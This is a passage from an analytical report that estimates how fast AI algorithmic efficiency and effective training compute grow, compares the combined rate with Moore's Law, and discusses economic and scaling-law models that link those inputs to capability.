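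Their proposed explanation is that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM kept growing with compute, past the 77-fold they estimate for 2017. Extending the trend to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for 2023, gives a 352-fold advantage. Another 3.7-fold comes from a change in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training text. The 2020 rule put too much compute into model size, which wasted little on small runs and more on large ones. Improvements that save the same proportion of compute at every scale together contribute 2.6-fold.

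Together these account for a gain of about 3,360-fold, or 2.1× a year, and scale-dependent changes make up 88% of it on a log scale. That leaves a factor of 6.5 of the 22,000-fold total unexplained. At a fixed 10¹⁶ FLOP, the paper estimates that algorithmic progress may have been only about 20-fold over a decade (1.35× a year), while Moore's Law gave 32-fold (1.41× a year). For small models, algorithms may therefore have improved more slowly than chips.

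The measured growth rate also depends on which older algorithm is the baseline. Suppose a developer trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts Transformer, which uses only part of the network for each token, on more compute every year without improving the algorithm. Its measured efficiency grows about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but doesn't grow relative to an ordinary Transformer, because the paper estimates a constant twofold advantage over that baseline.

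These results rest on a long extrapolation. The largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI notes that the LSTM runs stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, about five orders of magnitude short of 2023's training runs. A slightly different LSTM slope would change the total a great deal, and accounts of the paper give different totals. Tadepalli quotes 6,930-fold for 2012 to 2023, while Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* quotes 21,400-fold for 2017 to 2025.

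The conclusion that scale matters is better supported than any of these totals. The paper's constant twofold gain for mixture-of-experts is probably too low, since Forethought cites two studies that found gains of 7-fold at 10²² FLOP and 20-fold at 10²⁰, and in both the gain grew with compute. But Forethought also cites a paper in which filtering the training data helped small runs and hurt large ones.

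*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares two models of AI capability. In the first, capability is the product of algorithmic quality and training compute. In the second, an extreme alternative, better algorithms raise capability only while there is enough compute to exploit them. Both models can fit a period in which both inputs grew quickly. If compute stops growing, however, better algorithms continue to raise capability in the first model but eventually stop doing so in the second.

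Using the 21,400-fold total, Forethought roughly estimates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months (3.3× a year) when compute grew as it actually did, but only about every 13 months (1.9× a year) at a fixed 10¹⁸ FLOP. Nearly all of the slower rate comes from the one-off switch to the Transformer. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, estimates algorithmic progress at about 1.6× a year when data and model size stay the same.

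Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that this bias exists but argues that it is small in the figures AI companies use internally. In his hypothetical example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Its 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the newer model, so it reports a gain of about 3.3×. To remove the effect of scale, it should instead use the 2026 algorithms to train a model on the 2025 budget of 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 algorithms would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that model, the gain at fixed compute is 2.5×. The correction reduces the logarithm of the gain by about a quarter.

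The correction is modest because compute grew only threefold between the two measurements. If the company had compared 2026's algorithms with those of a decade earlier, the growth in compute would have inflated the gain far more. Davidson's argument therefore does little to support published estimates that span a decade, such as the 22,000-fold figure. It also relies on his guess about how companies measure progress, and he asks them to publish the figures that would settle the question.

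### Choosing a value and an interval

The choice of growth rate for algorithmic efficiency depends first on the scenario, because the rate is different if compute stops growing.

| Estimate | What it measures | Growth factor | Log growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Compute to match AlexNet, 2012 to 2019 | 1.7× | 0.54 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Compute for a given image-classification score | 2.5× | 0.92 |
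| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Rebuilt pre-training gain, compute growing | 2.1× | 0.74 |
| *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* | Pre-training compute, 2012 to 2023 | 2.7× | 0.99 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Running cost, science questions | 3.2× | 1.17 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Mostly pre-training | 3.6× | 1.27 |
| Ho and colleagues | Capability scale, mostly pre-training | 5.9× | 1.77 |
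| Epoch AI | Best guess including post-training | 10× | 2.30 |
| Scher | Catching up, median | 16× | 2.77 |

The catch-up figure doesn't apply to a forecast of the frontier in which compute keeps growing, and the image-classifier estimates are too old to count for much. The five language-model estimates, from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* down to Ho and colleagues, have a median of 3.2× a year, so 3× is a sensible central value.

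Tadepalli pools four sources, giving half the weight to the price study and a sixth each to the two statistical studies and the scale-independent gains (2.6-fold over eleven years, a log rate of 0.09). The weighted average log rate is 0.5 × 1.17 + (0.99 + 0.09 + 0.92) ÷ 6 = 0.92, or 2.5× a year, with a 95% range of 1.5× to 7.5×. He is estimating the cost of running models, so the heavy weight on prices suits his purpose better than it would suit a forecast of training. His method also averages the widths of the sources' intervals and ignores the differences between their central values, so adding a source with a very different central value does not necessarily widen the combined interval.

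The upper end of the range may also need to be higher, because most of the estimates describe pre-training. Much recent progress has come from post-training, the later stage that shapes how a model behaves and reasons. Epoch AI reports that reasoning models improved results on some benchmarks by roughly as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute would. Developers publish too little about post-training compute for anyone to convert such gains into a yearly rate. Epoch AI's guess of 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×, is meant to include these gains, but its author says the guess might change from day to day.

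Most of this evidence falls between 1.5× and 10× a year, around a central estimate of 3×. In natural logs, the central estimate is 1.10 and the range is 0.41 to 2.30, which extends further above the estimate than below it to reflect post-training. The 3× already includes the gains from scale, so compute growth should have a weight of one when the two are combined.

If compute stops growing, the evidence supports algorithmic efficiency growth closer to 1.6× a year. The plausible range runs from about 1.1×, which counts only the gains that don't depend on scale, to close to the full 3×, which Davidson's argument supports.

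## Combining the rates and comparing the total with Moore's Law

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about 5× a year since 2020, and algorithmic efficiency has probably grown about 3× a year. Multiplying the two rates shows that effective compute has grown about 15× a year, doubling every three months. The plausible range is about 7× to 50× a year, and nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the algorithmic rate.

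Counting doublings per year makes the drivers easy to combine and compare, because doublings add when growth factors multiply. Moore's Law is half a doubling a year. Chips that improve 1.49× a year contribute 0.58 doublings, larger training budgets contribute the remaining 1.75 doublings of compute growth, and algorithms add 1.58. The sum is 3.9 doublings a year, nearly eight times the Moore's Law rate, and better chips account for 15% of it.

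### Published totals

Most published totals are close to 10× a year. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, multiplies 4× for training compute by 2.5× for algorithms, which gives 10×. A footnote splits the growth in compute between better chips and higher spending. Compute that doubles every six months grows 16-fold in two years. Moore's Law accounts for a factor of 2, so spending must account for the other factor of 8, or 2.83× a year. Genewein and colleagues multiply 1.5× for chips, 2.5× for investment and 3× for algorithms to get 11.25×, which they round down to 10×. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Moorhouse of the research organisation Forethought, combines 4.5× for training compute with 3× for algorithms and reports the result as "over 10x". It then adds two more drivers, which give much higher figures.

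| Source | Growth factors | Total a year | What grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 300,000 × 25 over about six years | 14× | Effective compute of the largest training runs |
| Korinek | 4 × 2.5 | 10× | Effective compute of frontier training runs |
| Genewein and colleagues | 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 | 11.25×, rounded to 10× | Effective compute of all AI hardware |
| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | 4.5 × 3 | 13.5×, given as over 10× | Effective compute of frontier training runs |
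| The same, with post-training | 10 × 3 | 30× | Training compute needed to match the best models without new methods |
| The same, with inference | 10 × 2.5 | 25× | Copies of a fixed model that could run at once |
| The same, with both | 25 × 3 | 75× | The same, with post-training gains |

The agreement around 10× is weak evidence, because the three recent estimates share their sources. All three take the growth of training compute from Epoch AI's data and cite *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. That paper's central estimate works out to 2.7× a year, which Korinek rounds to 2.5× and MacAskill and Moorhouse round to 3×. An error in either source would shift all three totals in the same direction.

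Rounding the annual rate also makes a large difference. Genewein and colleagues use their rounded rate of 10× a year to project that effective compute will grow 10 billion-fold in a decade. At 11.25× a year, it would grow about 32 billion-fold.

Hernandez and Brown's 2020 estimate is the only one in the table with a chart that separates the drivers over time. They split the compute trend into Moore's Law and "money/parallelization". Doubling every two years gives 8-fold growth over the six years, which leaves a factor of 37,500 for money. On a log scale, chips contributed 13% of the total growth, money 67% and algorithms 20%. They thought the algorithmic part was too small, partly because they had measured a 60-fold gain in machine translation in only three years. The compute figure may be too large, given the newer estimate for AlphaGo Zero.

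MacAskill and Moorhouse also estimate the total by comparing two models. GPT-4 used about 11,000 times as much training compute as GPT-2, which was released around four years earlier, and they credit algorithms with another 5-fold to 50-fold gain. They conclude that effective compute grew between 100,000-fold and a millionfold, or 18× to 32× a year. This is higher than 13.5× because GPT-2 dates from the catch-up period of language models, so starting from it overstates the long-run trend.

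### Totals that include post-training and inference

Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains come increasingly from work done after the main training stage, so a total that leaves out post-training is probably too low. However, a rate for post-training is hard to find. The 30× figure relies on Anthropic's informal estimate that post-training adds 3× a year, and Epoch AI notes that Anthropic gives no reasoning for that estimate.

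The 25× figure measures yearly growth in the number of copies of a model of fixed ability that the available chips could run. MacAskill and Moorhouse use it to estimate how fast the total research effort of AI systems could grow. They assume that the compute needed to run such a model falls 10× a year and that the hardware for running models grows 2.5× a year, so a company that could run 1,000 copies this year could run 25,000 next year.

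They take the 10× from the growth of effective training compute, assuming that doubling it halves the cost of running a model of the same ability. Their footnote gives two other exchange rates. In a simple board game, ten times as much training compute cut the compute needed during play by a factor of about fifteen. For language models, they reason that shrinking a model by a given factor takes training progress equal to the square of that factor. The first rate would raise 25× to about 37×, and the second would lower it to 2.5 × √10, or about 8×.

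Running a model that scored about 65% on a broad knowledge test cost $20 per million tokens in late 2022, and a better model later cost about $0.04, a 500-fold fall in under three years. That supports an estimate of roughly 10× a year, but part of a fall in price comes from competition between sellers.

The 75× figure multiplies the increase in copies by post-training gains, but the two partly overlap. Many post-training methods teach a model to reason for longer before it answers. A chip doing this extra reasoning cannot also run an extra copy, so the calculation counts some inference compute twice.

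These larger totals are not comparable to a growth rate for training compute. A forecast of what the best model can do should use the training figure, with some allowance for post-training. The 25× figure describes the size of a workforce, and it holds only if developers use all their progress to run more copies and none to make models smarter.

### Attempts at an extended Moore's Law

Nobody appears to have published a formula that extends Moore's Law to several drivers of AI progress and fits each driver's rate to data. The closest attempt is the work of Chien-Ping Lu. Lu (2025), in *The Race to Efficiency*, starts from the finding that a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text, falls as a small power of training compute. The paper then lets the efficiency of computing double γ times a year while the power supply stays constant. After *t* years the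 loss, as a fraction of its starting value, is

*R*(*t*) = (1 + (2^(γ*t*) − 1) ÷ (γ ln 2))^(−κ),

where κ describes how quickly loss falls with compute. The part in brackets is total compute so far, measured in units of the first year's compute. Lu sets κ to 0.048 for language models and uses γ = 0.5 to represent Moore's Law.

Cutting the loss by about a third, to 0.68 of its starting value, takes about 3,000 times the initial compute. If efficiency doubles every two years, that takes about 20 years. The chip and algorithm rates that Genewein and colleagues use multiply to 4.5× a year. If efficiency grew that fast, γ would be 2.17 and the same cut would take under six years.

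Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, splits efficiency into four factors:

efficiency ≈ silicon × numerical × architectural × systems.

Silicon gains come from transistors and memory, and numerical gains come from shorter number formats. Architectural gains come from designs that do less physical work for the same result, such as using only part of a network at a time. Systems gains come from software that keeps chips busy. Because these factors multiply, their doublings per year add up to the combined rate. The 2026 version also applies the formula only to the part of the loss above a floor, because no amount of compute makes text perfectly predictable.

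Lu does not estimate a rate for any of the four factors and calls the split "only heuristic" because they interact. The paper shows how to calculate an overall rate by dividing log₂ of the improvement by the number of years. The 16-month doubling that Hernandez and Brown measured works out to 0.75 doublings a year. The cost of getting GPT-3.5's score on a knowledge test fell 280-fold over about two years, which works out to 4.1 doublings a year. Lu warns that the two rates are not comparable, since the first is for training an image classifier and the second is for the price of using a language model. The formula also measures efficiency per unit of energy, while most forecasts use dollars.

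Other papers cover part of an extended Moore's Law. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* charts the doubling times of several AI trends next to Moore's Law but does not combine them. *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* (2025) fits several components, but they are successive S-shaped waves of AI development, not drivers. Its model fits the history better than a single exponential on all four measures it uses. One of these, the Akaike information criterion, penalises extra parameters, so the better fit does not come only from having more of them. The model is useful evidence about the shape of past growth, but it gives no rates for chips, spending or algorithms.

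### Counting each driver once

Lists of drivers often include data. For example, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) names compute, data and algorithmic efficiency as the key factors behind past progress. This is a reasonable description, but multiplying the growth rates of all three would count the growth of data twice.

Training compute already depends on the amount of data. Lu gives the usual approximation, *C* ≈ 6*ND*, where *C* is training compute, *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable settings in the model) and *D* is the number of training tokens. Doubling the data while keeping the model the same size doubles the compute.

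How much of compute growth goes into data follows from the scaling law that Lu and Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* both use:

loss = *E* + *AN*^(−α) + *BD*^(−β).

For a fixed compute budget, the loss is lowest when moving a little compute between *N* and *D* no longer reduces it. At that point α*AN*^(−α) = β*BD*^(−β), so *N*^α grows in proportion to *D*^β. Since *N* is proportional to *C* ÷ *D*, this gives *D* ∝ *C*^(α/(α+β)). Epoch AI uses α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, which makes the exponent 0.55. If compute grows 5× a year, the data grows 5^0.55, or about 2.4×, and the model grows about 2.1×. Together these account for the full 5×, so multiplying compute growth by a separate 2.4× for data would count the data growth twice and give 12×.

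Gains from better data are already part of measured algorithmic efficiency, so a rate for data never needs its own place in the product.

Post-training is harder to separate. According to Epoch AI, three of the main estimates of algorithmic progress (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's, Ho and colleagues' from 2025, and Scher's) include some post-training gains, while *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* covers only pre-training. Multiplying the pre-training estimate by a post-training rate is valid if the rate is sound, but multiplying any of the other three by that rate counts some gains twice. Anson Ho's personal guess of 10× a year, from his article for Epoch AI, already includes post-training, so raising it to 30× to account for post-training would be a mistake.

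Developers often use a large model to write training material for a smaller one, through distillation or synthetic data, but estimates of training compute usually cover only the smaller model. The gains from the large model's compute then look like algorithmic progress. This misattributes the gains rather than counting them twice, and it makes algorithmic progress look less dependent on compute than it is.

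Algorithmic progress also uses compute directly, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ,

where *A* is algorithmic efficiency and *E* is the compute that researchers use for experiments. (This β describes how much harder new ideas become to find, and has nothing to do with the β in the scaling law.) Dividing both sides by *A* shows that the growth rate of *A* is proportional to *E*^λ ÷ *A*^β. It stays constant only if the top and bottom of that fraction grow equally fast, so the log growth rate of algorithms settles at λ ÷ β times the log growth rate of experimental compute.

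Experiments use separate chip time from the final training run, so a total built from past rates of training compute and algorithmic efficiency does not count them twice. Adding research compute as another driver would count them twice, because their benefit is already in the algorithmic rate. If a laboratory's chips grow 3.3× a year, including them would raise a total of 15× to about 50×. The formula also links the two rates, so a scenario with slower compute growth should also have slower algorithmic progress.

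Combining the rates can also leave out some sources of savings. Hernandez and Brown describe a contest in which the cost of training an image classifier to a fixed score fell 184-fold, from $2,323 to $12.60, in less than a year. Better algorithms and chips could not have achieved that alone, and Hernandez and Brown attribute notable shares of the drop to cheaper cloud computing and better use of each chip. Those gains are mostly one-off, since a chip cannot run above its peak speed, but they can make a cost trend measured over a short period look very fast.

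### The error in the total

Genewein and colleagues warn that the uncertainty in each rate compounds in the total. Epoch AI's 2024 estimate for all notable models is that training compute grows 4.1× a year, with an interval of 3.7× to 4.6×. In rounded figures, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* estimates that the compute needed for a given result halves every 8 months, with an interval of 5 to 14 months. A halving every 8 months is a gain of 2^(12/8), or 2.83× a year. Multiplying the two rates gives 11.6× a year.

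The error in the total is calculated from the interval for each rate. Each interval's half-width is half the difference between the natural logs of its two ends. The square root of the sum of the squared half-widths is the half-width for the total. Adding this to the log of the total, subtracting it from the same log, and converting both results back to growth factors gives the two ends of the total's interval.

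| | Growth factor | Log growth rate | Half-width in logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4.1× (3.7 to 4.6) | 1.41 | 0.11 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 2.8× (1.8 to 5.3) | 1.04 | 0.53 |
| Total | 11.6× (6.7 to 20) | 2.45 | 0.55 |

Uncertainty in the algorithmic rate accounts for 96% of the variance in the total, so knowing the growth rate of training compute exactly would narrow the interval only from 6.7–20× to 6.8–20×.

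The calculation combines a 90% interval for compute with a 95% interval for algorithmic progress. Putting both at 90% gives about 7× to 18×. The algorithmic interval is also asymmetric, and keeping its two sides separate puts the top of the range at 22×. Neither change matters much. The method assumes the two errors are independent. If they were perfectly correlated, the half-widths would add to 0.64 and the range would be 6× to 22×. Correlation has little effect here because one of the errors is so small.

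The choice of interval for algorithms matters far more. Using the recalculated interval for the same study, 1.5× to 64× a year, gives a total between about 6× and 260×, a range so wide that it rules out little except slow growth.

The current rates are 5× (4 to 6) for compute and 3× (1.5 to 10) for algorithms. Multiplying them gives a total of 15×, and combining their upper and lower uncertainties separately gives a range of about 7× to 50×. This range is not a formal confidence interval because the algorithmic range is a judgement about conflicting studies.

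Intervals also don't account for errors that come from the choice of data. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* originally assumed that spending on training would grow 34% to 91% a year. In October 2023, Epoch AI changed the range to 146% to 246% because it switched from the trend for only the very largest training runs to the trend for all significant ones. The two ranges, each meant to cover 80% of the possibilities, do not overlap. Moving from the middle of the first to the middle of the second multiplies the yearly total by 1.8.

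Forecasters with more than a few drivers usually estimate the error by simulation, as Epoch AI does in that model. A program draws a rate for each driver from its distribution, multiplies the rates together, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the results gives the interval. Unlike the square-root formula, this method can handle lopsided distributions and limits on growth.

### The comparison

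The table divides the log growth rate of each total by 0.35, the log growth rate of Moore's Law with a two-year doubling.

| Trend | Growth factor | Doubling time | Times as fast as Moore's Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore's Law | 1.41× | 24 months | 1 |
| Chips alone, performance per dollar | 1.49× | 21 months | 1.2 |
| Chips and algorithms, if algorithms slow to 1.6× without more compute | 2.4× | 9.6 months | 2.5 |
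| Chips and algorithms, Korinek's rates | 3.5× | 6.6 months | 3.6 |
| Chips and algorithms, Genewein and colleagues' rates | 4.5× | 5.5 months | 4.3 |
| With spending, Korinek | 10× | 3.6 months | 6.6 |
| With spending, Genewein and colleagues | 11.25× | 3.4 months | 7.0 |
| With spending, current rates | 15× | 3.1 months | 7.8 |
| Copies of a fixed model | 25× | 2.6 months | 9.3 |
| Copies, with post-training | 75× | 1.9 months | 12.5 |

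Estimates of speed relative to Moore's Law vary less than estimates of the growth factor. From the slowest total that includes spending to the fastest estimate of copies, the growth factor rises 7.5-fold, but the speed relative to Moore's Law less than doubles. Similarly, the current total's range of 7× to 50× is 6 to 11 times as fast as Moore's Law. A forecaster who is unsure whether effective compute grows 10× or 20× a year can still say that it grows several times as fast as transistor counts did.

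Comparing percentage increases instead of log rates would produce much larger ratios. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* states that 25× growth in AI research effort is 600 times as fast as the 4% annual growth of human research effort. This divides a 2,400% increase by 4%. The log rates are 3.22 and 0.039, so AI effort grows about 82 times as fast, roughly a seventh of the published ratio. Comparing percentages would also put the 11.25× total at 25 times the rate of Moore's Law instead of 7.

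### Whether spending belongs in the comparison

Moore's Law describes the number of transistors on a chip, so buying more chips doesn't speed it up. The 15× total, however, includes growth from higher spending. A frontier training run costs about 3.5× as much each year, according to Epoch AI, and this increase in spending accounts for almost half of the growth in effective compute.

A fair comparison of the technology with Moore's Law therefore leaves out spending. If investment stopped growing, a case Genewein and colleagues consider, chips and algorithms alone would still cut the cost of a fixed piece of AI work by 4.5× a year. At their rounded figure of 4×, a job that costs $1 billion in computing today would cost about $244,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. The cost of a fixed piece of work, which Pilz and colleagues connect with wider access to AI, improves about four times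 as fast as Moore's Law.

If spending stopped growing, even 4.5× a year would be a high estimate, because algorithmic efficiency might then grow only about 1.6× a year instead of 3×. A constant budget would still buy more compute each year as chips improved, so the combined rate probably lies between 2.4× and 4.5× a year, or 2.5 to 4.3 times as fast as Moore's Law.

Moore's Law needed growing budgets too, but AI research has grown far faster than chip research, which rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or about 7% a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* measures research effort by averaging the growth of each input, weighted by its share of the cost. It cites estimates that the staff of frontier laboratories grew 2× to 3× a year, the world's total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3× a year, and salaries make up about a third of development costs. If staff grew 2.5× a year, chips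 account for the other two thirds of the cost, and the laboratories' own chips grew as fast as the world's, research effort grew about 3× a year.

In logs, AI research effort has grown about 16 times as fast as chip research did, but algorithms have improved only about three times as fast as transistor counts. The comparison is rough because it compares a few growing laboratories with a whole industry, but it suggests that AI's faster technological progress depends on a rapid expansion of research that Moore's Law did not require.

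The trends also differ in how long they have lasted. At two years per doubling, transistor counts grew about 3 million-fold between 1971 and 2014. Effective compute growing 15× a year would grow that much in about five and a half years, and better chips and algorithms without extra spending would take about ten. The AI trend has produced similar growth in a fraction of the time, but nobody has seen it last 43 years. Spending growth can't last that long. Korinek notes that current trends would lead to trillion-dollar training runs by the end of this decade.

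The long-run average for chips is also an odd comparison for a technology as young as AI. Components per chip doubled every year from 1959 to 1975, then slowed to half that rate, which people now call Moore's Law. Compared with the early trend, chips and algorithms combined improve 2.2 times as fast, and the full 15× total grows 3.9 times as fast. The early chip trend lasted sixteen years, whereas estimates of algorithmic efficiency for language models go back only to 2012, so the AI trend has had less time to slow down.

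A forecast of what the best models will be able to do should still include spending, because extra compute improves a model whether it comes from better chips or a bigger budget. With spending included, the rate is 15× a year, nearly eight times Moore's Law. The rate without spending, 4.5× a year or about four times Moore's Law, better describes how fast the technology itself improves.

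## Converting inputs into capability

Ten times as much effective compute lowers a language model's avoidable prediction error by only about 30%. A forecaster who knows that effective compute grows 10× or 15× a year still needs a rate for converting that growth into capability, and the rate depends on how capability is measured.

Economists estimate how inputs convert into capability by comparing the output of a whole research field with the computers and people that produced it, while AI researchers compare the test scores of individual models with the compute used to train them.

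### AI research as a production process

*Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, by Michael Douglas and Sergiy Verstyuk, takes the economists' approach. It uses a Cobb-Douglas function, the weighted product whose exponents sum to one:

*Y* = *A* × *K*^α × *L*^(1−α).

*Y* is a year's output of AI research, *K* is computing capital, *L* is the number of researchers, and *A* is productivity, which accounts for any output the two inputs do not explain. The exponent α is the elasticity of output with respect to computing capital.

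Douglas and Verstyuk build *K* from US statistics. Dividing each year's investment in computers by the price of computing speed gives the new capacity *I*, in operations per second. The stock then follows

*K*ₜ = (1 − δ) × *K*ₜ₋₁ + (1 − 0.5δ) × *I*ₜ,

where δ is the yearly depreciation rate. New machines lose only half a year's value because they arrive throughout the year. Nearly all the growth in *K* comes from the falling price of computing, since investment grew slowly and computers lose their value fast. For *L*, Douglas and Verstyuk use the number of people working as computer systems analysts or computer scientists. Both series cover far more than AI, which does no harm as long as AI's share of each stays constant, because a constant factor ends up in *A*.

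A regression of output on computers and staff would give a biased α. Managers hire people and buy machines when research is going well, so the regression would mix up cause and effect. Douglas and Verstyuk take α from payrolls instead. If research output sells at a price *p* and a researcher earns a wage *w*, a profit-maximising employer hires until the last researcher adds exactly as much value as they cost:

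*w* = *p* × (1 − α) × *Y* ÷ *L*, which rearranges to *wL* ÷ *pY* = 1 − α.

Payroll's share of value added (sales minus purchases from other firms) therefore equals the exponent on researchers, and α is the remaining share. In the US scientific research and development industry, payroll was about 80% of value added in 2017, so α is about 0.20. For the whole US economy, α is about 0.45.

The 0.20 may be too high, because the calculation credits computing with everything except payroll, including energy. But it was not chosen to make the model fit. Douglas and Verstyuk fit only one number to each measure of output, the average of ln *A*, which moves the predicted line up or down without changing its slope.

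### An index of thousands of benchmarks

Output is harder to measure than inputs. Douglas and Verstyuk measure it with yearly counts of AI papers and patents, ratings of chess programs, and scores on a language test and an image-recognition test. Because models soon reach the top of any single benchmark, they also built an index, the Aggregate State of the Art, from 8,858 task and data set pairs in the Papers With Code database.

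The index works much like a stock market index. Each day, it averages the percentage improvements over previous records, giving more weight to benchmarks with more recorded results. It multiplies that average by the number of benchmarks that improved that day, divides by the number that joined the database in the past year, and compounds the daily results. Suppose three benchmarks improve one day by 2%, 5% and 10%, and have 10, 20 and 70 recorded results. The weighted average is 8.2%. If 300 benchmarks joined in the past year, the index rises by 8.2% × 3 ÷ 300, or 0.082%.

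This keeps the index growing as models near the maximum score on old benchmarks, but its growth rate depends partly on whether benchmarks report accuracy or error. Raising accuracy from 98% to 99% counts as an improvement of about 1%, but as a 50% improvement if the benchmark reports the error rate, which falls from 2% to 1%.

Papers and patents have doubled about every ten years over the five decades of data. The benchmark index and chess ratings have doubled every 2.5 to 3 years, as have patents since 2012. The model explains 88% of the variation in papers and 93% in patents, but only 66% to 79% in the benchmark measures, which have 9 to 22 observations each. A model can easily explain a high percentage of the variation when both series rise steadily, so the slopes are a better test than the fit.

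### The 5:1 argument

Computing power doubles about every two years and the number of papers every ten, five times as long. This is the expected difference if the elasticity of papers with respect to computing power is 0.20. Moore's Law has a log growth rate of 0.35 a year, so papers should grow at 0.20 × 0.35, or 0.07 a year. Dividing 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, by 0.07 gives a doubling time of about ten years.

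The calculation leaves out researchers, who have four times the weight of computing. Douglas and Verstyuk give no growth rate for them, only that their number rose faster than total employment and that this growth slowed substantially after 2000. If the number of researchers grew 3% a year, it would add 0.80 × 0.03, or 0.024, to the growth rate of output, which would then double about every seven and a half years. At 5%, output would double about every six and a half years, and at 9%, researchers would contribute as much to growth as computing.

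The ten-year doubling therefore holds only if the number of researchers barely grew or productivity fell. With 3% growth in researchers, *A* would have to fall about 2.4% a year. A decline is plausible because Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity in chips fell 6.8% a year. The data also suggest a decline, since papers and patents grew more slowly than the model implies. They were mostly above its predictions in the early decades and below them in the last one.

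The benchmark index, by contrast, has a log growth rate of 0.23 to 0.28 a year, and growth in computing at the pace of Moore's Law explains only 0.07 of that. The number of researchers would have to grow by more than 20% a year to explain the rest.

### Whether AI's share of computing stayed constant

A growing share of computing going to AI would close less than a fifth of the gap, by a rough estimate. Douglas and Verstyuk assume a constant share and test this with Nvidia's revenue, which was equal to 1% of US investment in computer equipment in 2001, 3% in 2010 and 18% in 2022. The assumption is clearly wrong. The sixfold rise after 2010 is 16% a year, a log rate of 0.15. Adding that to the 0.35 for computing in general and multiplying by 0.20 gives 0.10, or a doubling every seven years. The estimate is rough because Nvidia sells worldwide and many of its chips went into games.

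Using training compute for *K* gives a larger correction. Douglas and Verstyuk cite an estimate that the compute used to train milestone models doubled every six months between 2010 and 2022, or 4× a year. That rate gives growth of 0.20 × 1.39, or 0.28 a year, which is a doubling every 2.5 years. This matches the benchmark index but worsens the fit to papers.

But the compute for one model is only part of the compute that researchers use. Final training runs took a minority of research compute at the three companies for which Epoch AI could compare the two. One can stand in for the other only if both grow at the same rate. For recent years, 4× may be about right at the largest companies, since Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total capacity has grown about that fast. The share going to AI can't exceed 100%, so growth from raising that share will eventually run out.

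The elasticity looks just as doubtful for today's AI companies. Anthropic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai spend more on compute than on everything else, according to Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%*. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on research and training compute and $2.7 billion on serving customers. That leaves at most $2.9 billion for staff, so compute made up at least 59% of the cost of research. By the payroll method, α would be about 0.59 instead of 0.20.

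The table holds the number of researchers constant and varies the other two assumptions.

| Elasticity of computing | Growth of AI computing | Output doubles every |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.41× a year | 10 years |
| 0.59 | 1.41× a year | 3.4 years |
| 0.20 | 4× a year | 2.5 years |
| 0.59 | 4× a year | 10 months |

Either correction alone brings the model near the 2.5 to 3 years of the benchmark index. The evidence favours making both corrections, but the model then overshoots so far that *A* would have to fall by more than 40% a year to compensate. The original model's good fit is therefore weak evidence for an elasticity of 0.20, since errors in the elasticity and the growth rate can cancel out.

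Payroll shares also can't determine the size of the exponents unless we assume they sum to one. They give the weight of computing relative to researchers, but not how strongly output responds to both together. If doubling both computers and staff raised output only 1.41-fold, exponents of 0.59 and 0.41 would become 0.30 and 0.21, but the company's accounts would look the same. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* derives the same link between cost shares and elasticities, but uses it only to build an index of research effort, with a separate parameter for how much a given increase in effort adds to progress.

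### Scaling laws

For individual models, that evidence comes from scaling laws, which describe how a model's errors fall as its training compute grows. Researchers train models of the same design at different sizes, so compute changes but the algorithms don't. Douglas and Verstyuk report that performance typically rises with the 0.05 to 0.15 power of compute, and with up to the 0.6 power for some game-playing systems. They point out that the typical range is close to their 0.20. However, a scaling law holds for one kind of model on one task, while the 0.20 covers a whole field in which researchers keep inventing new kinds of model.

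The exponent for language models comes from the loss formula used earlier to separate data from compute. When a developer divides compute well between a larger model and more text, the avoidable loss (the part above the floor) falls with the 0.28 power of the data, and the data grow with the 0.55 power of compute. The avoidable loss therefore falls with the 0.154 power of compute (0.28 × 0.55), so halving it takes 2^(1 ÷ 0.154), or about 90, times the compute. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) gives the same figure.

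The exponent has an enormous effect on the compute needed.

| Exponent | Compute needed to halve the error | Time needed if effective compute grows 15× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1,000,000× | 5.1 years |
| 0.10 | 1,000× | 2.6 years |
| 0.15 | 100× | 1.7 years |

Small exponents are common outside language models too. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) examined chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. Each extra unit of computing power improved results only slightly, but computing accounted for at least half of the improvement because the amount in use had grown 38% to 145% a year since 1990.

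### Why exponential compute gives linear gains

A model's loss says little about what the model can do. Fogelson and colleagues connect it to test scores with a simplified argument. Let *h* be the avoidable loss per token. The probability of getting one token right is then about e^(−*h*). If an answer needs *T* tokens, all of them have to be right, and errors are independent,

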